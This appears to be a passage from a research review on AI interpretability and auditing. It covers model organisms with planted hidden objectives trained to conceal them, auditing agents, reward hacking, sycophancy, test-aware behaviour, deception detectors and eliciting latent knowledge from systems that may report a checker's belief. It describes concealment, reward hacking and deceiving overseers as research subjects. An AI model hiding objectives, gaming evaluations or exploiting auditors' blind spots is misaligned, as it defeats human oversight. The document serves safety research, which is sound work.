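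An explanation might help predict a system's answers simply because it is sensible. Most systems probably give weight to the same symptoms, so one system's reasons could help predict another's answers. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a system in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The gain in predicting answers was smaller in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that systems have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it seems to be. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge.

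Depending on the system, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations that improve prediction on average can therefore still mislead someone who relies on a particular one. Mayne and colleagues also note that their systems had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and that the results may not carry over to systems that do.

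### Rival accounts that pass the same tests

An explanation can give correct predictions and still be wrong about what happens inside the network, much as birds and mammals can have the same blood oxygen even though they breathe differently. To test a claim about what happens inside the network, researchers have to change something inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its standard a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the system answered "Austin" after a feature that seemed to stand for Texas became active. When the experimenters replaced that feature with the corresponding one for California, the system answered "Sacramento".

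Lindsey and colleagues found the feature in a substitute network, trained to imitate the original but be easier to read. Šekrst and Geld compare the substitute to an animal that biologists study in place of another. But Lindsey and colleagues observed the effect of the change in the original network, which biologists can rarely do with the animal they are ultimately interested in. If the substitute were misleading, it would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original.

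The experiment still does not show whether the feature stands for Texas or for the answer "Austin", because replacing it with its Californian counterpart should produce "Sacramento" in both cases. To find out, a researcher could ask for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas and make the same replacement. If the feature stands for the state, the answer should become "Los Angeles". If it stands for the name of a capital, the answer should stay "Houston" or perhaps become "Sacramento". Further tests can rule out other explanations, but only those that somebody has thought of. Šekrst and Geld point out that a feature active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large southern cities in general.

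This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence could single out one account even in principle. It affects lists of features as well as explanations of single answers. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two versions of the same autoencoder, trained from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. At most one of the two lists can therefore be the complete list of the network's features. The low overlap doesn't show whether the features that only one version found are real, because two versions that each found a random 30% of a very long list of real features would also share about 30% of their findings.

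Rival accounts of a feature matter only if they differ on something the investigator cares about. Someone who wants to predict answers about state capitals can ignore whether a feature stands for Texas or Austin, but someone who plans to remove a dangerous tendency by deleting a feature needs to know what else that feature does.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Finding and testing features one at a time takes a lot of work. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, which replace the list of directions with ordinary English. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a short description, and another copy turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original vector, and the reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variance.

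Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the vector, not that it correctly explains what the vector does. Their example is a description with two parts: the vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the system deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the vector. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the system is estimating the reader's social class, might not make the reconstruction any worse. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar with artificial data, where autoencoders rebuilt most of each vector from the wrong features.

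Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had measured how removing individual claims about the text affected the reconstruction. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which suggests that training rewards truth to some extent. But removing false claims that were close to the subject did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the reward depended on closeness. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. Both patterns were noisy, and nobody ran the test on the disputed claims, which are about what the system was doing or why. Šekrst and Geld therefore show that training doesn't ensure the accuracy of such claims, but not how often they are wrong.

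The descriptions have led to discoveries when researchers could check them in another way. After descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. In another test, the description of a half-finished couplet showed a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this altered the reconstructed vector, and added the difference to the system's activations. The system then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

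Šekrst and Geld want researchers to use this editing method routinely on claims about a vector's role. If changing the claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the reconstruction doesn't support the claim. If the vector does change, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the network and see whether the system behaves as the claim predicts. They also recommend separating what identifies a vector from what explains it, and reporting how often checkable claims turn out to be false.

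This would catch many errors, but it would not always single out the right account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for systems that believed they were being tested but did not say so. The signs of this belief rose and fell as expected when they made prompts more or less realistic and when they altered the activations directly. Šekrst and Geld reply that a vector that tracked only artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark would change in the same way. The difference matters because a system might notice odd wording without behaving any differently, whereas one that believed it was being tested might behave well only for the test. To check whether a description has identified a hidden belief or goal, testers would need a system whose beliefs or goals they already knew. The nearest they have are systems that researchers have trained to have a known flaw.

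## Carrying results from planted test cases to real ones

A model organism is an AI system that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where it means a species studied in place of another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, explain that naturally occurring flaws are hard to study because investigators often don't know the truth about them and can't easily rule out other explanations for what they see. If someone has planted the flaw, that person can check whether an auditor has identified it correctly. Here the model is the system with the planted flaw, and the target is a system whose flaw arose unintentionally in ordinary training.

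### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the language model. Three of them found the objective, partly by inspecting features that a sparse autoencoder had picked out. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

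A team can play such a game only once with a given system, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single system with 56. They made each system by training Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious AI system, PRISM-4, with one of 14 flaws. Some flaws, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some of the models subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

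Sheshadri and colleagues planted each flaw in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that displayed the flaw and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the flaw. Many of the resulting systems confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Some systems were trained only to imitate replies from which a language model had removed the confession. Others were also trained to avoid the original confessions, and these confessed less often. With 14 flaws, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 systems in total.

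The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a system and then made ten guesses about its flaw. It succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. The agent audited every system 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
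| User sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the system continues raw text instead of taking part in a conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the system's reply. The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for these tools. Without the helper, the agent often failed to use the tools or used them badly.

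Tools that read or change a network's activations helped less. On document-trained systems that had only imitated cleaned-up replies, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On systems that had also learned from the confessions, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. For example, one system cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, often made systems report faults they did not have, which the agent then pursued.

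The agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses, so its success rate measures sensitivity, as does the finding that nearly every human carcinogen causes cancer in rats. The success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound system. Llama also had flaws of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues had not removed, so an agent could find one of these and get no credit for it.

### How the planting affects the finding

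Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of its audits of the easiest group, the document-trained systems that had only imitated cleaned-up replies. It succeeded in 22% of its audits of the hardest group, the transcript-trained systems that had also learned from confessions. For the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 percentage points over ordinary conversation.

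The most successful tool may have worked so well largely because of how the researchers planted the flaws. Text completion with a helper found 87% of the flaws in the easiest group and 83% in the other document-trained systems, but was much less successful on transcript-trained ones. A system trained on documents about its own flaw is likely to produce similar text when given a document to continue. A system that developed a flaw by accident would not normally have been trained on 40,000 documents describing it. User sampling exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers in a similar way, because the system wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

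Planting can also leave traces in activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished system further on data about a single subject. They fed ordinary text to the system before and after this training and took the average difference between its activations. When they amplified this difference and added it back while the system was writing, the output often revealed the subject. For example, a system trained on false facts about baking might start writing about cakes even when the prompt had nothing to do with food. An auditor can therefore find a planted flaw from such a trace, using a method that might miss a flaw acquired gradually from varied data.

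Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training made the trace harder to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much such choices matter. They planted three harmless quirks in two small language models: a set of false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes and adjusted them so that every version of a quirk appeared about equally often in relevant conversations. Differences in how easily a method found a quirk were therefore very unlikely to come from some versions displaying it more often.

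The differences were large, and the ranking of the recipes depended on the quirk, language model and interpretability method. In eight comparisons using one method, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, at least for the baking quirk, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the results.

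In one recipe, meant to be more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues repeated a late stage of a system's original training with some of the data altered to favour the quirk, rather than adding the quirk to a finished system. The resulting systems were usually among the hardest to interpret. Systems that had learned a quirk by imitating the answers of another flawed system were also hard to interpret. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk in 16% of tests on these systems, compared with 41% for systems that had learned the quirk directly.

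If a method finds only quirks planted with one training recipe, its success is little evidence that it would find natural flaws. But harder test cases aren't necessarily more realistic, since training by imitation may hide a quirk better than ordinary training would. The test systems were also tiny and their quirks harmless, and the most successful methods compared each system with the original, which an auditor of a real system may not have.

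Results can also differ from one kind of flaw to another. Africa and Mani used 108 model organisms to test methods that train a system to give consistent answers. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a system exploits faults in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy, in which it agrees with users who are wrong. Someone who had studied only reward hacking might have recommended these methods for sycophancy too.

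### Scoring an organism for naturalness

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that researchers check how natural an organism is before using it to judge an interpretability method. They assume that a realistic organism behaves like the original system except where the planted flaw is concerned, and they measure this in several ways:

| What they measure | How | Ideal result |
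|---|---|---|
| The flaw | How often it appears with and without its trigger | Often with, rarely without |
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice exam questions | Same score as the original |
| Conversation | Another language model grades the replies | Same grade as the original |
| Written reasoning | Another language model guesses which of the two systems wrote a solution | Right half the time, as by chance |
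| Activations | Share of words decoded from the average activation difference that relate to the flaw | None |

Existing organisms did poorly on some of these measures. One group, which had learned hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car, scored 86% as well as the original model on conversation but only 47% as well on the naturalness of its reasoning. These organisms had learned to answer only yes or no and gave no reasons even when asked, so an auditor would have had more trouble with them than with a realistic system. Damage from training can therefore make a flaw harder to find as well as easier. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, a method that translates activations into words worked better on those that had kept more knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

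Wang and colleagues then built organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The activations of organisms that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more about the racial bias (correlation 0.49). For a bias about women, the activations of organisms that conversed more like the original model revealed less (correlation −0.40). Naturalness was therefore correlated with the results, but not in a consistent direction, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that it caused the differences.

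They recommend making an organism more natural by mixing its parameters with the original's:

new parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × flawed

Setting *q* = 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting *q* = 0 restores the original system. For one organism with a bias about age, reducing *q* to 0.8 left the bias about as common as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning moved closer to the original's. But *q* = 0 guarantees a perfect score by removing the flaw entirely, so a higher score after mixing doesn't by itself show that the organism is more realistic. The method is useful because it can repair the damage without removing the flaw.

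Making a planted test case more natural in one way can also make it less natural in another. Minder and colleagues recommended adding general conversations to the training data to weaken the trace in activations. When Wang and colleagues did this, the systems picked up the style of those conversations. Bulleted lists appeared in 11% of their written reasoning, compared with 1.5% of the original system's.

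### What partial evidence can support

Nobody can compare planted flaws directly with undiscovered natural ones, so researchers need another basis for judging which organisms are natural. That basis differs between Wang and colleagues' measures. Companies release systems that know a great deal and converse well, and a flaw in such a system leaves most of that knowledge and skill intact. A researcher can therefore reject an organism that repeats itself in ordinary conversation without knowing how natural flaws arise or what they look like inside a network.

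The measure of activations is harder to justify. It decodes 20 words at each of five positions in a text, 100 in all. Suppose that 5 of the 100 relate to an organism's flaw, which is a nearly perfect score. The organism is still too hard a test if a natural flaw of the same kind would typically produce 20 such words, and too easy if it would produce none. Researchers can't find out which by measuring the original system, because it doesn't have the flaw. Wang and colleagues describe their measures as proxies for realism and warn that researchers could end up improving the scores rather than the realism.

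Developers know something about how natural flaws arise, because they have records of how they trained their systems. This supports Szablewski and colleagues' attempt to plant a quirk during a normal stage of training. As with aflatoxin in rats and mice, they can compare models with one another to find out which steps matter, then check whether real training resembles one version or another at those steps. The comparison doesn't make the audit redundant, because knowing that a system learned from human ratings, for example, doesn't reveal whether it has a hidden flaw.

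Some natural flaws are visible in behaviour. Developers can measure sycophancy, for example, by testing whether a system agrees with mistaken users. They could then try an interpretability method on both planted and natural sycophancy. If it found 80% of the planted cases and 50% of the natural ones, they could estimate how much planted cases overstate the method's success. But auditors most want to find flaws that do not show in behaviour, and the estimate may not hold for those because visible flaws are not a random sample of all flaws.

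Researchers who plant a flaw in a model may also be unsure whether it is the kind of flaw they want to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers methods for detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To test such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If they train a system to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, they know what it will do, but it could be responding to the name without trying to affect what Alice believes, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to think.

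If a detector finds no strategy in the Alice system, the detector might be bad, or there might be no strategy to find. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the circumstances to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other person believes. For example, researchers could tell the system that Alice already knows the right answer. If it still gives her the wrong one, a simple reflex becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers can gather this kind of evidence without first validating the detector, although Smith and colleagues think working out what a system believes may be difficult and in some cases impossible.

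A system that lies because its instructions describe a deceitful character may be trying to deceive someone or may only be playing a part. AuditBench trains Llama to play a character called PRISM-4, so the same doubt applies to any claim about the model's motives. The doubt hardly matters when testing whether an agent can discover that the model flatters people, because the model flatters them either way.

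### Questions whose answers the checker doesn't know

Developers may one day ask AI systems questions whose answers they can't check, such as whether a complicated program contains a subtle fault. The problem of training a system to report what it believes in such cases is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

Suppose developers train a system to say whether programs are sound, and a human checker rewards the answers she believes are right. A system could do well by reporting either whether the program is sound or what the checker would believe.

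| Program | Checker's belief | System that reports the truth | System that reports the checker's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | "Sound" | "Sound" |
| Obvious fault | Faulty | "Faulty" | "Faulty" |
| Subtle fault | Sound | "Faulty" | "Sound" |

If training includes only the first two kinds of program, both systems receive every reward, and more data of those kinds would not separate them. Including the third kind without correcting the checker gives the truthful system fewer rewards than the other. If she is wrong about one program in 100, the truthful system earns 99 rewards and the other earns 100.

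Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into theorems. They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If *Y* is the fact in question, *o* is what the system observes, and P gives its beliefs, the answer *y* is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

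If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time and repeats one of his rare mistakes, the referee is being honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a capable enough system with enough information. Rewarding such a system for true answers would therefore reward honesty, if the checker could recognise which answers were true.

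Their results about fallible checkers concern "robustly capable" systems, which choose the best possible answers for their goal under every relevant change in circumstances. There are two main theorems:

- If the checker makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system reports the checker's belief and is therefore dishonest.
- If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour one robustly capable system over another, it may produce a system that reports the checker's belief.

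Predictability matters because if a checker pressed the wrong button at random, a system would have no pattern to imitate, and its own best guess would still earn the most on average. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that each question is about the value of one variable, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the answers affect only the reward. Without shared variables, the problem would probably be harder, because it might be unclear what an honest answer would be.

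The theorem about a checker who makes no mistakes in training shows only that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. A system that reports the truth and one that reports the checker's belief would give the same answers in training, and could differ only once the checker makes mistakes. Real training methods may well favour one of them, for instance because it is simpler for a network to learn. But it isn't obvious which is simpler, because reporting the truth requires a good understanding of programs, while reporting the checker's belief requires an understanding of programs and people, or perhaps only of the faults people notice.

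The theorem also does not rule out training that uses more than a system's answers. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as a possible source of feedback. If a method could show whether a network was working out the fault or the checker's opinion, developers could reward it for working out the fault. They would first have to test the method on systems known to do one or the other, and again ask how natural those systems were. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) tests related model organisms, which underperform on hard vulnerabilities but not on easy ones, and checks them for unusual behaviour and incoherent preferences.

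Developers could also collect programs that the checker approved but that later failed in use, leave them out of training, and ask the system whether each one is sound. If the system called them sound, it might be reporting the checker's belief, or it might have missed the faults itself. If it called them faulty, it would not be imitating this checker, but it could still be imitating a better one, such as a checker who had seen the later failure reports. It would then be wrong wherever that checker was wrong.

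### Checking the checker

Replacing the checker with a better one leaves the same problem for the faults that the better one misses. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that repeating this replacement has no natural end. Any evaluator, human or program, fails to detect some differences, and its verdicts can't depend on them. If a sound program and a faulty one look the same to a checker, examining them again won't reveal the fault to her. Finding her limits would take a sharper evaluator, whose own limits would then have to be found.

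The argument is about certifying everything an evaluator might miss. It is much easier to show that an evaluator misses one particular thing, and whoever shows it doesn't have to be a better evaluator overall. Suppose one reviewer notices programs that leak passwords but not programs that fail in leap years, and another does the reverse. Each can reveal something the other misses, and together they catch both faults. Mahran's rule is that an extra evaluator adds something only if it distinguishes two things that all the existing ones confuse, so a third reviewer who notices only leaked passwords would not help.

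Mahran's model is simpler than real checking because an evaluator in the model either can or cannot distinguish two things. A reviewer who spots a certain fault in 60% of her readings would miss it in all of three independent readings only about 6% of the time, so rereading can help with faults she sometimes notices, though not with those she never does.

A checker can also improve by gaining access to something new rather than by becoming more skilful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet about one degree from the calculated place, using a telescope to check the calculation without needing to be a better astronomer. Similarly, people who could never find a fault by reading a program may notice when it pays the wrong person. They can learn from such failures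 how often the earlier reviewers were wrong about programs of that kind, but they can't learn this for faults that cause no visible failure.
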